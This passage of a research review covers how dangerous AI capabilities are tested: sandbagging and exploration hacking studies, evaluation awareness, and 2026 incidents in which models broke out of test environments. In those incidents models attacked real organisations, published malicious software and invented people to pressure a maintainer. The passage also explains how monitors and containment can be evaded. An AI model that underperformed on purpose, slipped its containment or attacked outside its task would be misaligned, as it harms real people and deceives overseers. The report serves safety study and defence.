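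An attacker might also put back some hazardous biological material that OpenAI had removed from gpt-oss's original training data. There is indirect evidence that this would bring no quick gain. OpenAI's o4-mini had not had its biological data reduced in the same way, yet it scored about the same as gpt-oss on biology tests after similar training to remove refusals.

The comparison with other open models is biased toward caution. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, so they underestimated what attackers could do with its competitors. This makes gpt-oss appear to add more to the existing danger than it did.

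Relying on such comparisons is risky over a series of releases. If each developer shows that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, open models could become dangerous without any single release appearing to matter much. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and advise developers to also consider absolute risk.

### Tests of other open-weight models

The results for gpt-oss can't be assumed to hold for the open models that followed it. Zhang notes that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, outscored GPT-5 on many reasoning tests. Yet *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer is known to have reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

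*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) studies more specialised models, which are trained on biological data and can make predictions about genetic mutations and how harmful a virus is. It investigates whether malicious fine-tuning can overcome developers' efforts to keep dangerous material out of the training data.

Testers also have no settled method. They have to choose a training algorithm, learning rate and number of training steps, and a different choice might produce a more dangerous model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make them rigorous.

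### Safety margins and retest dates

Even a test that matches today's attackers can become outdated as people find better ways to use the same model. Developers can allow for this with a safety margin, a gap between the measured score and the threshold. Shah and colleagues report that developers express these margins in months or in "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as the resources behind a model. The margin should give the developer time to prepare safeguards before the model reaches the threshold.

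METR proposes adjusting the measured score upwards before comparing it with the threshold. The size of the adjustment depends on the developer's plans. A developer that intends to publish the weights, for example, must allow for any fine-tuning others might do.

To estimate how large the adjustment should be, METR (2024) examined how much earlier models had improved after their initial training. It built agents on successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and tested them on a mix of moderately easy tasks. The differences in score gave a rough estimate of how much OpenAI's later training had added. In an unfinished proposal, Eli and Joel suggest forecasting future compute-equivalent gains, the measure that Davidson and colleagues used.

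A developer can turn such an estimate into a retest date. Suppose a model's time horizon is about 2 hours, but the uncertainty in the measurement means that it could be as high as 4. The threshold is 16 hours, and the developer expects better elicitation to multiply the horizon by four each year. The time until the model might reach the threshold is:

log(threshold / highest plausible score) / log(yearly growth factor) = log(16/4) / log(4) = 1 year

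If the developer needs four months to retest the model and install safeguards, it should start retesting eight months after the first test. If the horizon grew by a factor of 16 each year, the model could reach the threshold in six months, and the developer would have to start after two. METR designed its protocol to take less than a month and cost less than $2 million, so retesting every two months could cost up to $12 million a year.

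The calculation assumes steady growth, but elicitation can also improve suddenly. UK AISI estimated that a larger token budget raised the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The same sevenfold increase would raise the example model's highest plausible horizon from 4 hours to 28, which could put it past the threshold at once. Testers should therefore try every known improvement during the test and keep the margin for those that nobody has found yet.

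Retesting suits hosted models because the developer can still act on the result. As Clymer notes, this depends on the model staying secure on the developer's servers. If a thief copies the weights, the developer can't act on later test results for the stolen copy.

A developer that publishes the weights gives it up voluntarily, so the margin has to cover every improvement people might make for as long as the model remains useful to attackers. If the growth in the example continued for three years, the horizon would increase by a factor of 64, so the model's highest plausible horizon at release would have to be no more than 15 minutes to stay below 16 hours.

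That requirement may be too strict. Improvements to a fixed set of weights will probably slow down, and attackers may have better models to choose from within three years. But the developer would be relying on both predictions and could not withdraw the model if they were wrong. The developer could still use a later test to warn defenders about what the model can do and to help decide whether to publish the next one.

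## What if the model underperforms on purpose?

Better scaffolds, larger budgets and more skilled testers reveal a model's best performance only if the model is trying. A model that deliberately does worse on a test than it could is sandbagging. In his Redwood Research essay, Joshua Clymer imagines a prison warden who tests how clever a prisoner is by asking him to try to escape. The prisoner has an obvious reason not to try hard. A model might have a similar reason if it expects a high score to lead to retraining or restrictions.

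### Other causes of a low score

Sandbagging is easy to confuse with three more ordinary problems.

| Cause | What happens | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines the task or avoids the harmful part | Helpful-only training |
| Imitation of people | The model does the task as a person would, although another method would suit it better | Training that rewards results and lets the model find its own method |
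| Under-elicitation | A poor prompt, missing tools or a small budget holds the model back | More work on the setup |
| Sandbagging | The model could do the task with the same setup but does it badly on purpose | Possibly, training on the task itself |

Clymer expects helpful-only training to remove most aversion to harmful tasks, because the aversion would also appear in training if developers included some dangerous requests. But a sandbagging model might hold back only on the few tasks that matter most, in which case training on other tasks might not stop it.

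Sandbagging is also harder to spot than a refusal, because a wrong answer looks the same in the transcript whether or not the model knew the right one. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that testers have to measure sandbagging against the model's real capability, which they may not know. Its test instead compares the same model's scores under two conditions. In the first, the model receives only a data-analysis question. In the second, a note adds that the model has answered 10 questions correctly so far, and that any model with more than 10 correct answers will be trained to remove its ability to sabotage research. A lower score in the second condition suggests sandbagging, even if nobody knows the model's maximum. But the test would miss a model that held back equally in both conditions.

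### Why misuse is less of a concern

A criminal can exploit only the abilities that he can draw out of a model. If a model hides an ability from everyone, and testers more skilled than the criminal fail to draw it out, that is good evidence that he would fail too. But the model could still use the ability for its own ends. For example, a model that had hidden its skill at breaking into networks could use that skill after release, if it had some reason to.

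Clymer therefore treats the two cases separately. Human-bounding elicitation, described in the previous section, estimates what people could do with a model. A second kind, which he calls generalisation-bounding elicitation, estimates what the model might do by itself in situations that differ from the test.

The distinction doesn't hold if a model underperforms only when it recognises a test. The model would then work normally for the criminal, so the testers would have underestimated the risk of misuse as well.

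### Signs that a model is holding back

Clymer lists three kinds of evidence that a model is not sandbagging:

1. *The model cannot work out how to sandbag.* When he wrote the essay, Clymer thought that language models were barely capable of the necessary reasoning. This evidence has since become weaker. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that leading models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back during training when they know enough about their situation. They think the models' ability to reason this way is no longer the main obstacle, and that what they lack is a consistent tendency to act on it.
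2. *Its scores fit the trend.* A sudden drop compared with smaller or earlier models would be suspicious. However, many capabilities improve unpredictably anyway.
3. *Its pattern of successes looks normal.* Models usually do better on easy problems than on hard ones. Clymer takes the work of van der Weij and colleagues, who studied sandbagging in 2024, to show that such patterns can make it very easy to detect.

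A model that deliberately underperforms on a few tasks will have conspicuously low scores on them, and ordinary training is more likely to remove the behavior if it extends to many tasks. Underperformance is harder to notice when the ability is unfamiliar. For example, nobody knows how well a given model should be able to manipulate its own internal activity, so a low score would not be surprising.

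Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* suggests that testers also change something that should not affect the model's performance. If the model does much worse when they describe the same research as safety work rather than capabilities work, or vice versa, they should find out why.

### The argument for trusting fine-tuning

A developer who cannot rule out sandbagging can try to remove it by training the model on the dangerous task and then testing it again. Clymer breaks the case for this method into premises, which amount to three:

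1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance.
3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalises.

If all three are true, the model's score after training should be close to the best it would do in deployment, but each of them can be false.

#### The model may not underperform in training

Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly chooses five for training. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that training will miss it. If it sandbags on three, the chance that training misses all three is about 8%. As an example, Clymer suggests that a model might single out the task of secretly cooperating with other models, because that ability would be especially useful to it.

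Developers also make training tasks different from test tasks, since a model trained on the test task may learn a skill it did not already have. The more the tasks differ, the easier it is for a model to behave differently on them. Even if the tasks are identical, a model may be able to distinguish a demonstration written by someone else from its own work. Developers could mix human passages into the model's own output to make the two harder to tell apart.

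#### The training signal may not penalise underperformance

Training on demonstrations works only if someone can do the task as well as the model can at its best, and reinforcement learning works only if a person or an automatic check can tell the model's best work from its deliberately mediocre work. If neither condition holds, training doesn't push the model to improve and may instead teach it to exploit the graders' mistakes.

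This could happen before models surpass people in general. A model might recognise who runs an anonymous social media account from the writing style, when a hurried human tester would not. Good strategies for a model may also look strange to people. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts, so an agent that copied the experts might do worse.

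People can partly compensate by working more slowly, such as by spending a week on a demonstration of something the model does in five minutes. The problem is also smaller in cybersecurity than in most fields, because a program can check whether an attack worked even if no human could have carried it out. No comparable check exists for a research plan or a persuasive strategy whose value depends on events months later.

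#### Training may not remove what it penalises

Clymer expects training to remove sandbagging fairly easily in ordinary cases. The model has to follow an extra line of reasoning in order to fail, and dropping it is a simple change, much like learning not to refuse. But he also describes several ways in which this could go wrong:

- Good demonstrations are expensive, and the developer may have too few.
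- A model that sandbags very rarely loses little in training, so the habit may survive. This matters if a single success on any one of many tasks would be dangerous.
- Some abilities may not come directly from training. A model might learn from a month of experience because it has generalised from shorter periods, while its developer has no reliable way to train it over a whole month.
- In theory, an advanced model could interfere with the training process itself. Clymer is unsure whether this would work.

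Another weakness of reinforcement learning is that it only strengthens successful behaviour the model has already tried, so it can't help if the model never tries a good approach. Researchers call this exploration hacking when a model does it on purpose. Redwood Research proposes starting with human demonstrations, giving feedback on smaller steps, or training several different models on the best attempt that any of them makes. To keep underperforming, the model would then have to avoid every good approach consistently, since a few lapses might be enough to train the habit away.

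### Experiments with password-locked models

To test whether elicitation can recover hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities are of known strength. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, to answer as well as they could if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password and compared the result with the models' score when given the password.

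The researchers tested programming, mathematics, finding mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one branch of mathematics usually unlocked the others, and in some cases training on one ability unlocked others that had been locked with different passwords.

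Weak demonstrations worked less well. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an early open model, the locked models outperformed it but often fell well short of their hidden ability, no matter how many answers were used. This supports Clymer's concern about the second premise. If the best available demonstrator is weaker than the model, fine-tuning may underestimate what the model can do.

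Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability in programming and in finding mistakes, but not in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce. One of the methods generated 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in total. If each answer had a one-in-a-million chance of being right, the pass@k formula gives only about a 3% chance that at least one would be right.

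These models answered without the long reasoning that current ones use. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several elicitation methods on password-locked models. Fine-tuning methods generally worked better than putting solved examples in the prompt, according to a summary by Jang and colleagues.

### The auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which of their models had hidden capabilities, but evaluators of a new model would not. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether a team could find out. The researchers, from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models and chose the tests, and the blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

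Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked. Cedar did badly on many kinds of task, while Oak did badly only on hacking exercises with tools. The other three were benign, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives, to confuse the blue team.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three benign models and said it was confident that only Cedar should be deployed. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models, and it classified two correctly.

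| Method | Cedar (held back broadly) | Oak (held back on hacking) | Benign models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious | Some suspicious failures, but no proof | Many false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Smaller gains than some benign models | A gain of 8 points | Often similar gains |
| Probes for deception in the model's internal activity | Higher readings on many tests | No useful signal | False alarms, some caused by double negatives |
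| Training on one demonstration of the same task | Recovered all the hidden ability | Recovered all the hidden ability, but only after the game | Occasional gains of about 10 points |
| Training on a different task | Usually large gains | Almost no gain | Some gains |
| Training against refusals | No gain | No gain | No gain |

Training on the test task was the only method that recovered the full ability of both locked models. The training needed only one correct answer, written by a stronger model. The blue team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. But the team ran out of time to train Oak on hacking exercises. It trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement in Oak's hacking, and dropped its earlier, correct suspicion that Oak was sandbagging. Clymer's first premise fails here because Oak did not underperform on the tasks used for training.

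The size of an improvement also didn't reliably show how much a model had been underperforming. Training on one hacking demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so the training must have done more than undo the sandbagging. In noughts and crosses, training on one game brought most models close to 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves.

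Expectations misled the blue team too. One benign model was a copy of a small model that the team already knew to be harmless, with added layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The team was 95% confident that this model was sandbagging, partly because they expected a larger model to do better.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. They recommend that, for now, developers train models on the evaluation tasks whether or not they suspect sandbagging. For estimating maximum capability, it matters little whether the training overcomes deliberate underperformance or a poor setup. Detection still matters for other decisions, because a model that deceives its testers may be dangerous in ways that one held back by a poor setup is not.

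The recommended method has limits. Demonstrations by another model may disrupt a reasoning model's thinking, and for open-ended research there may be no ideal answer to demonstrate. The game involved only ten models, five of them in an easier trial round, and one blue team, so its results do not give reliable error rates.

### Results since the game

Reinforcement learning is less dependable for recovering hidden abilities than the 2024 experiments suggested. Jang and colleagues trained reasoning models to underperform on biology and AI research tasks, and the models' abilities stayed hidden even after further reinforcement learning. Some of the biology experiments imitated OpenAI's procedure for its worst-case test of gpt-oss. Fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations quickly recovered the abilities, and monitoring the models' reasoning or actions could also reveal the underperformance. A developer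 that relies on reinforcement learning to find a model's maximum therefore has reason to try demonstrations as well.

Probes remain unreliable. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), their accuracy varies between models and they often fail on kinds of deception unlike their training examples. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) tries to trace the mechanism behind sandbagging inside a model so that auditors can switch it off, and warns that a bad actor could misuse this knowledge.

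Some apparent successes in training models to stop underperforming may also depend on why the models underperformed. In experiments described in *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning*, models underperformed because their instructions told them to, and training restored their performance by making them worse at following instructions in general. That training would probably not have helped with a model that underperformed for another reason.

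### How realistic are the locked models?

In these experiments, the researchers deliberately made the models underperform. This resembles a dishonest developer training a model to deceive evaluators, as Volkswagen designed cars to hide their emissions in tests. Taylor and colleagues also consider accidental sandbagging, for example when a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge but only teaches the model not to show it. The locked models are less like a model that decides to sandbag in pursuit of some goal.

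Redwood Research doubts that the models in the 2024 experiments, which had learned to respond to a password, understood that they were sandbagging. A model that had to decide for itself when to hold back would probably have to reason about it, and testers who can read its reasoning might notice. But it might also adapt when testers tried a new method, which a password-locked model cannot do.

Greenblatt and colleagues give two reasons why hidden abilities might be harder to recover in real cases. Given the password, their locked models imitated a separate version trained to do the tasks well, which may have made the good behaviour unusually easy to bring out. The weaker model that they imitated without the password had also learned from good answers, which gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four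 times as many examples to unlock, though still few.

Clymer thinks that tests with several kinds of locked model could largely answer the concern about realism, because his argument for fine-tuning does not depend much on why the model underperforms. But these tests only use abilities that the researchers already knew how to bring out, so they cannot show that a method would recover an ability nobody has ever seen.

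### Evaluation awareness

To sandbag only on tests, a model must recognise them, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of ordinary use, then asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose or was meant to test the model.

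They report AUROC, the probability that a model will rate a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each of the three companies' families scored highest. An earlier study in 2025 by Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, but it used different transcripts and questions, so the figures are not directly comparable.

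Such measurements depend heavily on the method. Some models scored up to 0.08 lower with a fixed set of questions than with questions chosen for each model. The style of the ordinary conversations also affected the results. All the models rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, so a collection with many of these would give different results.

Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly and that the questions bring out its full ability. But a model that sandbags on other tests might also sandbag on this one, and better questions had already raised some of the scores.

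Models sometimes write, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of certain test runs. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures count only written remarks, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that do not reason before answering make such remarks less than 1% of the time.

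A model may also recognise a test, even remark that the task looks artificial, and still do its best. To find out whether knowing it is being tested changes a model's behaviour, researchers have altered the internal activity associated with that awareness. Several studies that Li and colleagues cite found that these changes affected how models behaved in safety tests. Such experiments require access to a model's internals.

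A sandbagging model could hide less of its ability if it couldn't always tell when it was being tested. Suppose a model holds back whenever it suspects a test, recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of ordinary conversations for tests. Users would notice that it did badly in a fifth of their conversations. Testers who made ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of seeing its full effort at least once (1 − 0.8^10). But the attempts would not be independent, because a task that looks artificial once will probably look artificial every time. Testers would learn more by varying the task's setting and making some versions closely resemble real work.

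## What risks does testing at the limit create?

The conditions that bring out a model's best performance also make the test more dangerous. Testers switch off the filters that block harmful requests, supply hacking tools and a large computing budget, and set a goal that would be criminal to pursue outside the test. If the test environment has a gap, a capable agent may pursue that goal against real people. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that this had happened in their cyber evaluations.

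The problem is partly circular because testers need to know how capable a model is before they can decide how securely to contain it, but they are running the test to find that out.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

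The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests that Irregular had built. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued the attack. The models had their usual safety training, unlike helpful-only models, but lacked the filters and monitoring that accompany a public release.

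In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed, and revised its explanation. It had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, largely because the models' written reasoning treated the targets as simulated. Its researchers then reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the targets were real had little effect on what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task.

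*Incident Report* (2026) explains that UK AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet, both to reproduce what a capable human attacker could do and to let the agents download tools. UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

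The activity began on 25 July, but UK AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when a general security system flagged unusual traffic. Nobody was monitoring the evaluation live. Errors in some prompts also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. These errors were only part of the cause, because the agent also went beyond the task in other runs where it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

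UK AISI later recreated the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They also repeatedly edited the summary of the agent's work to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026).

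Stating clearly what is off limits may still help with other models. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. But testers can't rely on instructions to contain an unfamiliar model. UK AISI (2026) concludes that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Pauses and new precautions

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that internal tests stopped only briefly, while external tests of unreleased models stopped for several weeks. Anthropic then added a program that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

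Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught the original incidents. The live monitors did so reliably. A separate kind of monitor, which looks for dangerous behaviour in a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in August. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes it had promised:

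- *Tighter internet controls.* Testers must now justify internet access for each evaluation, where cyber tests used to have it by default.
- *Live monitoring.* Software watches each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- *Redesigned tests.* Designers assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could affect, and check that the intended solution works.

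UK AISI described this as the first phase of the work, and it was able to resume most, but not all, of its evaluations. By August, it had also begun auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, and it planned to have METR review the incident independently.

The US government published ten voluntary practices for such tests on 16 October. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that organisations should let agents reach only approved addresses, through a monitored gateway, and start a run only if senior leaders accept the risk. Under the practices, designers should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration errors, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026).

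### How containment affects the score

Containment can lower the measured score because it rules out some of the methods an attacker could use. If C(B) is again a system's maximum capability within a budget B, then:

C_sealed(B) ≤ C(B)

Suppose a system solves 40% of a set of tasks offline and 55% when it can download any tool. The offline test underestimates the system's capability by 15 percentage points, however good the scaffold is.

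For many tests, little is probably lost by working offline. Anthropic already ran most of its cyber evaluations that way, and testers can install common tools in advance. Browsing hardly helped gpt-oss in OpenAI's hacking tests, although newer agents may use it better. Internet access can also inflate a score if an agent finds a published solution (see the next section).

The loss from sealing a test is greater for attacks that depend on outside services or on deceiving people. A sealed copy of UK AISI's challenge would have had no software maintainer for the agent to deceive. The researchers later reproduced such attacks in simulation, but only after a real incident had shown them what to include. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that it did not anticipate, in its tests before release, the situation in which Mythos 5 went wrong.

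Simulations also make it harder to tell why a model holds back. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they noticed the test. This uncertainty mainly affects estimates of propensity, since a model that recognises a test may still do its best.

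Live monitoring also distorts scores, because a run that a monitor stops has no final result. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the task in nine of its 43 runs in UK AISI's tests. Stopping all nine would have ended about a fifth of the runs early. Counting the stopped runs as failures would probably underestimate the model, since it might have gone on to solve the task properly. Leaving them out could overestimate it if agents tend to break the rules when they are stuck. Testers can report the score both ways, along with the number of runs they stopped.

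### Safer ways to test, and what they lose

Testers have several ways to limit the danger without giving up on realistic tests.

| Method | How it works | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated services | The agent uses sealed copies of websites, software registries and email, with scripted characters or other models in place of people | The variety of the real internet, real people's reactions, and any route that the designers did not think of |
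| Staged access | The agent works offline first, then with a few approved sites, and gets wider access only if the earlier stages went safely | Time, and any ability that depends on access the testers never grant |
| Component tasks | Testers measure each part of an attack separately, such as finding a flaw or writing a deceptive message | Evidence of whether the agent can connect the parts and recover from mistakes |
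| Human approval | A person must approve each run, or each action that reaches outside the environment | Speed, and the agent's freedom to work as it would for an attacker |

Component tasks are most informative when an agent fails one of them. If an agent cannot do an essential part of an attack even in isolation, with ample help and computation, it is unlikely to complete the attack by that route. Success on every part is harder to interpret because the agent might still fail to combine the parts.

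People can practically approve each run, but usually not every action within it. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An agent that acted once a minute for 20 hours would take 1,200 actions, so 122 such runs would require about 146,000 decisions. People's time would be better spent reviewing only requests to reach something outside the environment, while software approves routine actions inside it.

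Staged access can preserve much of the internet's usefulness for testing if testers control downloading and sending separately. An agent that needs a public hacking tool must download it, but it rarely needs to post messages, create accounts or upload code. A gateway that allowed only downloads from approved sites would have blocked most of the harmful behaviour in UK AISI's incident, if the agent could not get around it.

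That condition is hard to guarantee, as OpenAI's case shows. Even a contained agent can learn a lot about its surroundings. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) on its own research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

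Testers could measure how much containment lowers a model's performance by running the model on the same harmless tasks with and without approved downloads. They could use the difference to decide how much to increase the safety margin on tests that are too dangerous to run with outside access. This would be a rough guide, because the most dangerous attacks may depend more on outside access than harmless tasks do.

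### Dangerous models, test materials and results

Evaluations also produce things that would be useful to a criminal, such as helpful-only models. Someone who steals a model's weights gains little from having the helpful-only version, because removing refusals takes little training. That version matters more to someone who steals only a tester's login, because they could use the unrestricted model on the developer's own servers without knowing how to train anything. Every outside group with such access therefore increases the risk of a leak, and Anthropic now requires partners to meet security standards before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

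Test materials can be hazardous too. A set of expert questions and answers about making a pathogen may partly serve as a manual. Detailed results can reveal which steps of an attack a model is good at and which scaffold produced its best results. Withholding the software may not be enough if someone can rebuild it from a description. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on tests of whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, and on what this means for attempts to restrict access to them.

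Secrecy also protects tests that contain nothing dangerous, because models adapt to widely distributed tests, according to a Scale AI executive quoted by FedScoop. But secrecy makes results hard to check. If a developer withholds the tasks, the transcripts and the details of its elicitation, outsiders cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. Anthropic published one transcript from the malicious software incident so that others could build on its analysis, but in July it withheld the rest to protect the affected organisations. Developers can also let an independent reviewer see the confidential material and publish a judgement of it.

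The value of such a review depends on how much the reviewer may examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But the behaviour behind the break-in had emerged in May, according to CyberScoop's summary of OpenAI's technical report, so the outside analysis did not cover the weeks in which OpenAI missed the warning signs. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information, initially for eight weeks.

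Governments have also restricted what outsiders can learn. In June 2026, White House officials told the US testing centre to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The order also provides for classified benchmarks, The National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing* reports. Classification can protect dangerous test materials, but it prevents independent researchers from finding mistakes in the tests.

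Access for foreign testers has also become less certain. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). In October, a British minister said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). UK AISI still has no legal power to demand access, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it relies on the developers' goodwill.

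## What does a high score show?

A system that completes a task without cheating can do that task, at least with the scaffold, budget and environment it had. The danger this implies depends on how the test differs from causing real harm. The system may have seen the answers before. The task may have been tidier than a real attack, and a criminal may lack materials or practical skills that a model can't provide.

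Several of these problems affect METR's time horizons, which are among the most widely quoted results in the field.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. The calculation has four steps:

1. *Time people on each task.* METR averages the times of the people who succeed. For some tasks that nobody completed, it uses an estimate.
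2. *Test the model.* The model attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds at each.
3. *Fit a curve.* METR assumes that the chance of success falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as the logarithm of the human time increases.
4. *Find the crossing point.* The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

One way to write the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

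Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 50% chance for a four-hour task and a 20% chance for a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, and the model may finish them much faster.

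In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. METR recalculated the horizons of 14 models with this set, and the new figures generally fell within the old margins of error.

The growth trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with code written almost entirely by AI. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves changed much more. METR treats the average human time for each task as exact, although people's speeds vary. If those averages were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would be 2.3 times longer or shorter.

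Accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because the times of successful attempts understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more capable people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check. Nathan Witkin objects more broadly in *Against the METR graph* that METR took its human times from a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers.

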